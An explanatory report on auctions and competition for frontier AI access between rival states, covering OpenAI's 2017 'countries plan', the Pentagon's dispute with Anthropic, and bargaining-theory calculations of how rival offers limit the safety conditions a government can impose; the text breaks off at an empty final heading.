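# Auctioning frontier AI access between rival states, and its effect on governments' power to set safety conditions

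## What would it mean to auction access to frontier AI?

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, called developers, train them, and each developer decides, within the law, who may use its models. A developer would auction access by letting several governments compete for a model and accepting the best offer, which could be money, computing power or a favourable law. It could get much the same result without a formal auction by talking to two governments in turn and letting each learn what the other has offered. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, discussed a plan of this kind in 2017.

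Governments have reason to bid for access. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence. They cite a report by the developer Anthropic that a preview of its most advanced model had independently found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. A country is at a disadvantage if its enemies can use such a model and its own defenders cannot.

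Governments are also the bodies that many people expect to keep developers in check. A safety condition is something a party must do for the sake of safety to get or keep a deal, such as submitting to outside testing, guarding a model against theft, accepting limits on its use, or waiting. A party's safety leverage is the most burdensome safety condition it can impose before the other party walks away. It depends on the other party's outside option, meaning the best that party can get if it leaves the negotiation. If three governments are bidding for access, the developer doesn't have to accept very burdensome conditions from any one of them, which is the basic reason to worry about bidding.

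### What a developer can sell

Developers ordinarily sell access, the right to send questions to a model and get answers back while the model stays on servers run by or for the developer. They could instead sell the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer.

*Structured access* (2022) made an early case for keeping models in the cloud. Users cannot modify a cloud model, and the developer can cap the number of queries so that nobody collects enough answers to train an imitation. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists more of what a host can do: monitor usage, limit its rate, spot odd activity, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut a user off, or retire the model altogether. The developer has none of these powers over a downloaded copy. Its holder can strip out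 the safety training, retrain the model for another purpose, shrink it to run on cheaper hardware and pass it on, all without the developer knowing. Open weights also have benefits, including private use, independent auditing and adaptation to languages that the big companies neglect. For a government that fears being cut off, the main attraction is probably that nobody can take the copy back.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats model access as a spectrum and places the critical boundary where anyone can download the weights. A private sale of weights to one government would not cross that boundary, but it would still be very hard to reverse. Something close to such a sale has happened inside the United States. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, its supercomputer on a classified network, was running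 OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. Keating (2026), quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, reports in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases.

Developers also make custom models. Anthropic has built them for American national security customers. OpenAI held talks with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, about a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates, according to Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. For such a customer, OpenAI gives a finished model further training, for instance to handle a local dialect, because retraining one from scratch would cost too much. A developer can therefore include a custom model in a deal fairly cheaply.

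The value of access also depends on its timing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about fifty organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more recipients in over fifteen countries. A state might pay a good deal for a head start like that, and more for exclusive use. It would be paying partly to keep the model from its rival. The harm a state suffers when a rival obtains the model is what economists call an externality, a cost that a deal imposes on someone outside it.

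### What states can pay with

Money is the simplest form of payment, and the sums are already large. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run models, may matter more. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and that a one-gigawatt data centre takes close to forty billion dollars of capital. A country with spare power, land and cash can therefore offer a developer something it badly needs. OpenAI (2025) made the exchange fairly explicit when it launched OpenAI for Countries. The company offered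 to help governments build data centres at home and to provide their citizens with a customised ChatGPT. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate, OpenAI's own data-centre project. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the first partnership, which combined a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi with a second investment.

A state can also offer military contracts or favourable legal treatment, such as lighter rules, quicker permits or an export licence. The developer's home state, whose law governs its staff and exports, has an advantage over every other bidder because it can threaten the developer as well as offer it benefits. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War (the Pentagon) use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the Department threatened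 to drop the company, label it a "supply chain risk", and invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove these safeguards.

The label followed, and courts have since reached different conclusions. In August a judge in Northern California held that a designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). A month later a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company from military contracts (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). A foreign government can't punish an American company in a comparable way, though it can still bar the company from its domestic market.

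### Why a model is unlike a weapon

Bargaining over access to a frontier AI model is quite different from bargaining over a fighter jet. A country that sells a jet hands it to one buyer and can't sell it again. A developer can sell access to the same model to many states at once, as long as it has the chips to serve them all, and it can later stop providing that access.

A seller of access to a model can set safety conditions on its use, monitor whether the buyer follows them, and cut off access if the buyer doesn't. A seller of weights has to get everything it wants before handing them over, because afterwards it has only the buyer's promise. If states' bidding leads developers to sell weights instead of access, the sale removes most later opportunities to enforce safety conditions.

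Withdrawing access would not remove what a customer had already gained from the model, though. The partners in Anthropic's early-use programme had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by June 2026. A hostile user with a similar list would keep it after losing access. Cutting off a customer also costs the developer money, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad.

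A government, rather than the developer, may also decide who gets access. An export control is a law that requires a licence before listed goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the European Union lost access to Mythos in June 2026 because of an American export order, days after Anthropic had offered it. Washington lifted the controls within weeks, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). A sensible buyer will pay less for a service that a third party can switch off, and will start looking for a substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. Europe built Galileo and China built BeiDou because the United States could deny them its GPS signal in a crisis.

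### Rival buyers and rival sellers

Two situations get mixed up easily, and they have different effects.

In one case, a single developer has a model that nobody else can match, and rival states each want it and know that the others do too. Competition among the states strengthens the developer's bargaining position. If one government insists on six months of testing, the developer may prefer to deal with another that doesn't. States therefore lose leverage over the developer on safety.

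A developer may not stay alone at the frontier for long with any particular model. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months.

In the other, rival suppliers compete for a single recipient state, meaning one that gets its chips, data centres or model access from abroad. Nearly every country is in this position, because the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Such a state can accept an American offer with its conditions, or download a Chinese model and run it at home. Here competition strengthens the buyer, and the suppliers lose leverage over what the buyer does.

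How much they lose depends on how good the alternative is. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with that of the leading closed American models. In a simulated corporate network that took 32 steps to cross, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole route once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get quite that performance from them. Much routine defensive work, such as sorting through security logs, doesn't need a frontier model, so I think Kimi K3 is a serious alternative there, but it is still a poor substitute for a state that wants to find flaws before a capable attacker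 does.

The distinction doesn't depend on whether a country is rich or poor. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was one buyer facing rival sellers, and it reached an agreement with OpenAI within about a day of Amodei's public refusal.

### Who can impose conditions on whom

Safety leverage runs in three directions, the first of which is from a state to a developer. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is a mild example. It directs officials to design a framework under which developers would give the federal government access to their most capable models for up to thirty days before other trusted partners get them. The framework is voluntary, and the order rules out reading it as authority for a mandatory licence, so it is little evidence of the most that Washington could impose.

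A supplier state can have leverage over a recipient state. To get American chips and a five-gigawatt data-centre campus, the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. These terms are safety conditions to the extent that they keep chips and models from leaking to third parties. They are also ordinary alliance politics, and the two are hard to separate in practice.

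The third kind of leverage belongs to a developer whose model a state uses. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists a ban on directing autonomous weapons among the company's red lines, but the contract forbids the system from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the wording is only one layer of protection, since the models stay in the cloud, OpenAI runs the safety software around them, its own cleared staff remain involved, and it can end the contract if the Department breaks the terms. Most of these protections depend on OpenAI selling access to the model rather than handing over its weights. If the Department had the weights on its own machines, it could ignore the safety software and keep using the model after the contract ended.

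The episode is mixed evidence on whether competition between AI companies weakens safety conditions. The Pentagon could refuse Anthropic's two conditions partly because it had another supplier. But OpenAI says its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. If that is right, OpenAI did not win by asking for fewer safeguards, at least in the written agreement.

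### The main parties in December 2026

Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) are the leading American developers. Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek are the best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models. Nvidia designs the chips that most developers want, and factories in Taiwan make the most advanced ones. The American and Chinese governments are the home states that matter most. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) reported in July that both have been tightening control over frontier models. The European Union hopes to raise €200 billion for AI but still imports its chips. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests new models, although the White House reportedly wants an American review to come first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). In the Gulf, the United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion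 into AI since early 2024, and Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN plans 2,200 megawatts of data centres.

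## Has anyone tried to set the bidders against each other?

The closest known case is a 2017 discussion at OpenAI of what people inside the company called the "countries plan". Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described it in the New Yorker in April 2026, in an investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The plan never went beyond discussion, and the participants disagree about what they were proposing.

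### The countries plan

In 2017 OpenAI was a young non-profit laboratory with nothing a government would have wanted to buy. Its leaders hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any cognitive task a person can, and they often compared themselves to the makers of the atomic bomb. In a podcast interview transcribed in StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* (2026), Marantz says OpenAI had hired someone to work out an AI equivalent of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Page Hedley, who advised the company on policy and ethics, presented ways to avoid an arms race. One was an international body through which states would cooperate on AI safety, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*.

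Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its president, reportedly suggested that the company could make money by playing China, Russia and other powers off against each other, perhaps in a bidding war. This comes from Farrow and Marantz's account, which PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* quotes. Hedley remembers the logic as "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?" He also recalls that nobody disputed the premise that OpenAI might be selling Vladimir Putin the most destructive technology ever invented.

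Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the plan as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party acts in its own interest and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Every nation would need to fund OpenAI, he said, which "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". On this description, a government would pay mainly for fear of being the only one that hadn't. Auction theorists have studied sales like the one Clark described, in which fear of a rival raises the bids.

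Marantz says the idea began as a scheme for cooperation, turned into a fundraising pitch, and then became a proposal to sell to governments. OpenAI apparently pitched it to at least one outside investor.

Staff objected to the plan. A junior researcher remembers thinking during one meeting that it was "completely fucking insane". Some employees talked about quitting, and the executives dropped the plan. Hedley believes Altman always gave more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to that of a war between great powers.

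That threat was serious because good researchers had other places to go. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, had turned down six million dollars a year at Google to join, as Marantz recounts in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. The staff could leave, and OpenAI would have struggled to replace them, which gave them the kind of leverage a government would want. No government appears to have helped stop the plan.

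### What OpenAI denies, and what the documents support

OpenAI calls this characterisation "ridiculous" and says it never took such a plan seriously. It says that, at most, people had high-level discussions about frameworks that might encourage nations to cooperate. Brockman doesn't deny that the discussions took place. According to Marantz, Brockman says OpenAI was never going to auction AI to evil powers and that he had a more collaborative effort in mind. Marantz also heard of a version modelled on mutually assured destruction, in which every power would get an equivalent system so that none dared attack another. Another defence was that OpenAI had talked about giving the technology away, not selling it.

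The friendly and unfriendly readings of the plan differ only in what would have happened to a country that didn't pay. If it would have received the technology anyway, the plan was a sharing scheme, perhaps a reckless one. If it would have gone without while its rivals were supplied, the plan was the one Clark described. The participants' published recollections don't establish which would have happened.

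Farrow and Marantz also reviewed documents from the time. Based on these, they write that the plan was real and popular with executives, and that OpenAI abandoned it after employees discussed leaving. These findings are the best-supported part of the story. The accounts of Brockman's motives, Hedley's remark about nuclear weapons and the mood of the meetings all rest on what people remembered some nine years later.

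Two of the named critics also have reasons to think badly of OpenAI. Clark now works for Anthropic, a direct competitor. Hedley co-wrote a letter urging state attorneys general to block OpenAI's corporate restructuring (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025, *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI’s Latest Corporate Governance Pivot*). Marantz says he and Farrow were alert to competitors using the press to smear rivals, and that on this point "everyone in the room basically agrees that some version of this happened".

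A rougher version of the story was already public. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired earlier that year, said in an interview with Patel, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, that several people had told him OpenAI's leaders once planned to fund and sell AGI by starting a bidding war between the American, Chinese and Russian governments. He said he hadn't learned this while at the company and hadn't seen the memo. His account matches the later one in outline, but he may have heard it from the same people who spoke to the New Yorker, so it adds little independent confirmation. Al-Sibai, in *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*, reports that OpenAI responded in general terms, saying it shared his commitment to safe AGI and disagreed with his characterisation of its work.

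A seller can also try to get the effect of a second bidder without having one. Landymore recounts another New Yorker finding, that from 2017 Altman repeatedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he replied that he had "heard things". One official who looked into the claim concluded it was just a sales pitch.

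This is decent evidence that people who expected to need enormous sums, and who believed their product would decide the balance of power, thought of setting states against each other quite early on. It doesn't show how bidding affects safety conditions, because no government made an offer and OpenAI had no AGI to hand over.

### Whom developers say they will serve

By 2025 OpenAI had publicly sided with the United States. OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with governments, had three principles: to extend and maintain the company's technology leadership, to build a broad international coalition promoting "U.S.-built democratic AI", and to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. It's hard to see how OpenAI could auction a model to Beijing and Moscow without breaking the second principle. Friendly governments could still compete for its data centres and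 attention. The principles are also loose about who counts as friendly, since the programme's first partner, through the Stargate UAE project, was the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy.

Anthropic's rule is more specific. In September 2025 the company announced that it would stop serving businesses more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. The rule applies wherever the business operates. Anthropic already refused customers in China, but a Chinese company could get around that by signing up through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. The revenue that Amodei says Anthropic gave up by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party suggests that such restrictions are costly. But a company can be stricter about its customers than about its investors, and Marantz points out that Anthropic has also been raising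 money in the Middle East.

A developer whose rules exclude Chinese customers can't credibly answer an American demand by threatening to take its model to China. This gives some leverage to the governments it still serves, above all its home government. That leverage may not be reliable, because the companies wrote these rules for themselves and can rewrite them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the competition was among sellers rather than buyers. The US Department of War was a single buyer with several American developers to choose from.

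Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its model, Claude, became the Pentagon's preferred system for classified work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the appeals court's opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited use for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts, wording that prevents a supplier from forbidding any use the law allows.

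Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept. Amodei refused on the 26th. President Trump then barred the federal government from using Anthropic's tools. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

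OpenAI had already stepped in. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said of Altman, "I called Sam and he was willing to jump." According to the New Yorker, Altman had been negotiating with the Department for at least two days, during which he signed an internal memo claiming that OpenAI shared Anthropic's ethical boundaries. He also backed Anthropic's position in public.

As OpenAI describes it, the agreement Altman reached accepts the "all lawful purposes" language that Anthropic had refused. It relies on existing law, Department policy and OpenAI's safeguards around its models to prevent the uses that Anthropic wanted to prohibit outright. OpenAI has published parts of the wording. Marantz noted in April that the contract itself wasn't public, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Altman had secured a better deal.

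Altman says that $200 million is "peanuts" to OpenAI and that he took the contract to help. His defenders add that he kept it away from someone worse, probably Elon Musk, who owns the rival developer xAI. This may well be sincere, but any supplier can say the same about the next supplier, and if they all do, the buyer will always find one willing to accept its terms.

Anthropic went to court twice because the Department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August a judge ruled for Anthropic on one of them and, Kelley reports, found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Department had "ample support" for treating Claude's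 continued presence in its systems as a national security risk covered by that law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different legal powers. The surviving designation restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work. Those contractors can still use it in work for other customers. After the September ruling, Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review, and the panel delayed putting its decision into effect.

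### Can a buyer with several suppliers wear down a developer's limits?

Anthropic kept both prohibitions despite pressure from the Pentagon, and lost the customer. It also lost its say over how the Pentagon uses AI, because a prohibition in Anthropic's contract has no effect once the Department is running another company's model. A buyer in this position is limited by the most permissive supplier whose model is good enough for the job. A strict developer can keep its own models out of uses it objects to, and its example may influence other developers, but it can't set the buyer's terms unless the others hold out too. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed a letter defending Anthropic, but OpenAI still made a deal.

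This case may not generalise far. The contract was small for companies of this size, since $200 million is about one six-hundredth of the $122 billion that OpenAI had raised in its most recent funding round by April 2026. A developer can refuse that much on principle more easily than it could refuse a customer that provided a third of its revenue. The Department also allowed itself up to six months to remove Claude, and a supplier that is so deeply embedded has some leverage until it is replaced. Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for national security users before the dispute began, and it is unclear from the court's account whether commercial pressure had eroded the terms or Anthropic had sensibly adjusted them for a customer with unusual needs.

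It's also difficult to separate competition from punishment. If the Pentagon had only wanted a supplier without Anthropic's restrictions, it could have dropped the contract and signed with OpenAI. It also made its contractors stop using Claude on military work. The Department says Claude was a security risk, and the appeals court accepted that the Department had enough grounds to think so. Whatever the motive, other developers could see what might happen to them if they refused. An ordinary customer with several suppliers can't penalize a company that way, so competition by itself is probably less powerful than this case suggests.

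The dispute also doesn't fit well with the worry that governments will lose their power to insist on safety, because here the developer wanted the restrictions and the government wanted them gone. Having rival suppliers strengthened the government's bargaining position. A government in that position could also demand outside testing or better security against theft by telling each developer that a competitor had already agreed. Whether competition between developers is good or bad for safety therefore depends a good deal on whether the government or the developer wants the safeguards.

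### Auction or ordinary competition

Of these episodes, only the countries plan proposed an auction between rival states, at least as its critics remember it, and nobody held the auction. Altman's warnings to American officials about China were a sales pitch to one buyer. The Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI were ordinary competition between suppliers, except that the buyer could also punish the supplier that refused.

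## How does a rival offer limit the safety conditions a state can impose?

We can calculate a state's safety leverage if we know what each deal is worth to a developer. Economists who study pressure between states use nearly the same measure. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) defines a powerful state's "micro power" over a firm as the largest private cost the state can make the firm accept.

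### The basic calculation

Suppose state A wants a developer to accept six months of outside testing. A's whole deal, including money, chips and market access, is worth w_A to the developer before subtracting the cost of testing, c. If the developer has no other offer, refusing leaves it with nothing, so it accepts as long as c is no more than w_A.

Now state B offers a deal worth w_B, with conditions of its own that cost the developer c_B. If the developer must choose one deal, it stays with A as long as

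w_A − c ≥ max(0, w_B − c_B).

The "max" is there because the developer can turn B down if B's offer is worse than nothing. Rearranging gives the costliest condition A can impose:

w_A − max(0, w_B − c_B).

Suppose that, before any safety conditions, a deal with state A is worth 10 to a developer and a deal with state B is worth 8. If B's conditions reduce the value of its deal by 1, the developer can get 7 from B, so A can impose conditions that reduce the value of its own deal by at most 3. Without B's offer, that limit would be 10. B's offer therefore removes most of A's leverage, even though it is worse than A's.

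If B drops its own conditions, A's limit falls to 2, the difference between the two deals. If B then adds a subsidy of 3, A's limit falls to −1, and A would have to improve its deal to keep the developer even if it imposed no safety conditions. But each unit that A adds to its deal lets it demand one more unit of safety, so a rich state can keep strict conditions by offering a better deal.

A developer that accepts B's offer will usually lose something by moving. It may have to pay for new data centres, or lose researchers who won't relocate. If these losses total 4, B's offer is worth only 3 and A's limit rises to 7. Losing the OpenAI employees who talked of quitting over the countries plan would have been a very large loss of this kind.

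### Blocking the rival deal

A home state can also forbid the deal with B. Suppose its authorities block the deal with probability q, and fine the developer F when they do. B's offer is then worth

(1 − q)(w_B − c_B) − qF.

With a fine of 5 and a 30 per cent chance of blocking, B's offer is worth 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 5 = 3.4, so A's limit is 6.6. When the chance of blocking, q, reaches 7/12 (about 58 per cent), B's offer is worth nothing and A's limit returns to 10. Stricter enforcement doesn't raise the limit any further in this example, because the developer can always decline both deals.

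A bigger fine can make up for weak detection. With a fine of 63, a 10 per cent chance of blocking is enough to make B's offer worthless. But authorities sometimes punish companies that have followed the rules, and a bigger fine, unlike better detection, makes those mistakes more expensive for the companies. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a forum post by someone without formal training in game theory, examines this problem for a developer deciding whether to join a regulatory scheme. In its illustrative numbers, an honest member has a 6 per cent chance of a wrongful sanction. The fine has to exceed about 1.0 to deter cheating, but honest developers stop joining if it exceeds about 4.7. In the example of A and B, if A had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly imposing its fine of 63 on a developer that stayed, staying would cost that developer 1.26 on average, and A's limit would fall from 10 to 8.74.

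The value of q presumably varies a lot by type of deal, since a crate of chips is easier to hide than a public agreement between a developer and a foreign government.

### When the developer can serve both states

So far the developer has had to choose between the two states. If it can serve both, it gets (w_A − c) + (w_B − c_B) by accepting A's condition and w_B − c_B by refusing. It gets the same amount from B either way, so A's limit stays at 10.

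A state's leverage over a developer falls when a rival's deal is exclusive or would require the developer to relocate. A chip shortage can have the same effect if serving one state means turning the other away. Foreign sales alone don't reduce that leverage.

A may also want exclusivity because it fears B. If A asks the developer not to supply B, the developer loses 7 by agreeing, which leaves only 3 of A's 10 units of leverage for testing, security and everything else. Clayton and colleagues find a similar trade-off in their model of coercion. When a powerful state has little hold over firms that use a rival's technology, it gives up all payments from them to suppress that use. A home state can avoid the trade-off by outlawing the sale, to the extent that it can enforce the ban.

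If A is the developer's home state and controls export licences, it may gain leverage from foreign sales. If the developer would lose both markets by refusing A's condition, A's limit rises to 10 + 7 = 17. A has this leverage only while the developer can't escape its law by moving.

Some conditions cost the developer money in both markets. A delay before any release of a model might cost it 4 in A's market and 3 in B's. The total of 7 is within A's limit of 10. If business in B doubles, the same delay costs 10, and A can demand nothing more. However, a company sometimes applies one state's strict rule everywhere because making separate versions costs too much. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold cite Apple, which adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after the European Union required them. They doubt that AI will follow this pattern, since Apple and Meta have delayed or avoided launching some models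 in Europe.

A developer can add together the money from two customers, but a recipient state with two similar models doesn't get twice the benefit. Suppose an American model alone is worth 10 to a country, a Chinese one alone is worth 6, and both together are worth 11. If the country already has the Chinese model, it loses only 5 by refusing America's conditions, so it will reject any that burden it by more than 5. Without the Chinese model, that limit would be 10. A rival supplier can therefore weaken America's conditions even without an exclusive deal.

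*The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models two great powers that offer products to the same customer, using American chips and Chinese AI as an example. When the products are close substitutes, each power has a reason to make the other's product worse, because the customer could choose it instead. The United States might therefore withhold chips from Chinese AI firms, even though it would lose profitable sales. When the products do different jobs, the two powers have more reason to trade with each other.

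Even a small alternative supplier may considerably weaken a state's power to set conditions. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, argue that a state controlling 95 per cent of an essential input can dictate terms, while one controlling 85 per cent loses much of that power. Their main evidence is from finance. Russia spent the years after 2014 building up its own payment system and links to Chinese ones, which they think helps explain why the 2022 sanctions had a somewhat muted effect. For AI, market share is probably a poor measure of this power, because an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 is a possible substitute even if it has few customers now.

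### What the two sides would agree on

The formula gives the most that A could get by naming a condition and refusing to discuss it. In an ordinary negotiation, the developer would push back and keep some of the gains. Predictions of the result usually start with the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, which is the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Each side's gain is measured against what it would have if the talks failed.

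Suppose the developer and the state have 10 to divide, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. An equal split gives the largest product of their shares, 5 × 5 = 25, compared with 6 × 4 = 24 for the nearest whole-number split. If each unit of cost to the developer is worth one unit to the state, they settle on a safety condition that costs the developer 5.

Now suppose the state loses 6 if the talks fail, because its rival then gets the model. If the state receives x, it gains x + 6 compared with failure, and the developer gains 10 − x. The product of these gains is largest at x = 2, where both are 8. The developer keeps 8 and gives up only 2 to the state by accepting the condition.

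The rival's offer changes the 5/5 split only if a deal with the state would keep the developer from supplying the rival. If the developer will supply the rival anyway, the state loses 6 with or without a deal, and the split stays at 5/5.

In the 1980s the economists Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein, Avner Shaked, John Sutton and Asher Wolinsky developed the view that an alternative matters only if it beats the share its holder would get by bargaining. If B's offer of 7 were instead treated as what the developer gets if its talks with A fail, the developer would get 7 plus half of the remaining 3, and A would get 1.5.

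*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a game that leads to this outside-option principle. Two players take turns making offers, and each round of delay multiplies the value of the prize by a number δ, slightly below 1. A player who has just rejected an offer can leave and take an outside option. Without outside options, equally patient players with little delay between offers each get about half, or 5 if the prize is worth 10. An outside option worth 3 doesn't change this split, because a player who can get 5 by staying won't leave for 3. If the option is worth 7, the player will leave unless the other side matches it, and so gets exactly 7.

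The table applies both methods to the earlier examples, in which the developer must choose one deal.

| Situation | Worth of B's offer to the developer | Costliest condition A can impose | Condition the two sides would bargain to |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Rival offer | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Rival offer, moving cost of 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Rival offer, 30% chance of blocking, fine of 5 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 5 |

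If the principle is right, A only needs to reduce the value of B's offer to 5, not to zero, to restore the condition it would have obtained without a rival. With a fine of 5, a one-in-six chance of blocking the deal is enough. An export control that lets most deals through could therefore do a lot of good, at least for a state that was going to negotiate anyway.

The principle has some experimental support. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, found that it predicted bargains well compared with the conventional method. Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2015), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, tested bargaining rules on agreements that people were tempted to break, and found that a version of the principle did clearly better than versions of splitting the difference. These were laboratory bargains, though, and a government negotiating over a strategic technology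 may behave differently.

An outside option also differs from what each side has while the talks continue. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) considers two reasons for bargainers to settle, impatience and the risk that talks break down. If impatience is the main pressure, what each side earns during the standoff matters. A developer that keeps earning money from B while it argues with A is then in a stronger position, even if B's business alone isn't worth leaving for. If the risk of a breakdown is the main pressure, what each side would have afterwards matters, so the state's loss of 6 counts. That loss also counts if the developer can commit in advance to supplying the rival.

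Bargaining also favors the more patient side. When offers follow each other quickly, if the prize loses value half as fast for one side as for the other, that side gets two-thirds of it. A developer with a temporary lead has reason to hurry, and so does a government that needs the model to find security flaws before its enemies do. That urgency can weaken either side's bargaining position.

How much a developer gains from a second buyer also depends on whether the buyers bid against each other directly. Suppose A values exclusive access at 10 and B values it at 8. If both hear the developer's price and then make competing offers, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's results imply a price of about 8. If the developer instead talks to one buyer at a time and can switch only when it is about to make an offer, the price is about 5, the same as if B didn't exist. Threatening to switch to B doesn't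 help the developer, because B would bargain the price down to about 4.

These predictions are sensitive to the bargaining rules. For example, Shaked found that if a player can leave immediately after the other side rejects an offer, several outcomes are possible, including some in which a "final offer" works as a threat.

### How fear makes a state ask for less

States usually don't know how much a developer would accept. Suppose a state thinks the developer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The state names one condition, and the developer either accepts it or leaves.

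If the condition costs c, the developer accepts with probability (10 − c)/10. The state then gets c, assuming again that a unit of cost to the developer is worth a unit to the state, plus 2 for the other benefits of the deal. If the developer refuses, the state loses α, the harm from its rival getting the model instead. The state's expected result is

[(10 − c)/10](c + 2) − (c/10)α.

Raising c makes an accepted deal better for the state but a refusal more likely. The two effects balance at c = (8 − α)/2. A state with no fear of losing the model (α = 0) therefore asks for c = 4 and has a 60 per cent chance of getting it. At α = 4 it asks for c = 2 and has an 80 per cent chance, and at α = 8 it asks for no conditions.

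The developer's limit is the same in all these cases, but fear makes the state unwilling to test it. This happens only when the state is uncertain about the limit. If it knew the limit was 6, it could ask for 6, however frightened it was.

Developers have an incentive to make offers from other states sound attractive and their rivals sound dangerous. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Anthropic's warning that authoritarian regimes were "already actively courting American AI companies". The warning may well be true, but a government would want to see the offers before it relaxed its safety conditions. Officials made a similar check when they asked for the source of Altman's claims about a Chinese AGI project.

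A state may also fear the model itself. If it values each unit of the safety condition at 2 instead of 1, its best demand becomes (18 − α)/4. At α = 8, it asks for 2.5 instead of nothing. So whether rivalry stops a government from demanding safety conditions depends partly on whether it worries more about its rival or about an unsafe model. Fear might also lead a state to pay a developer from which it buys nothing, though that requires a different kind of threat.

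### After the data centres are built

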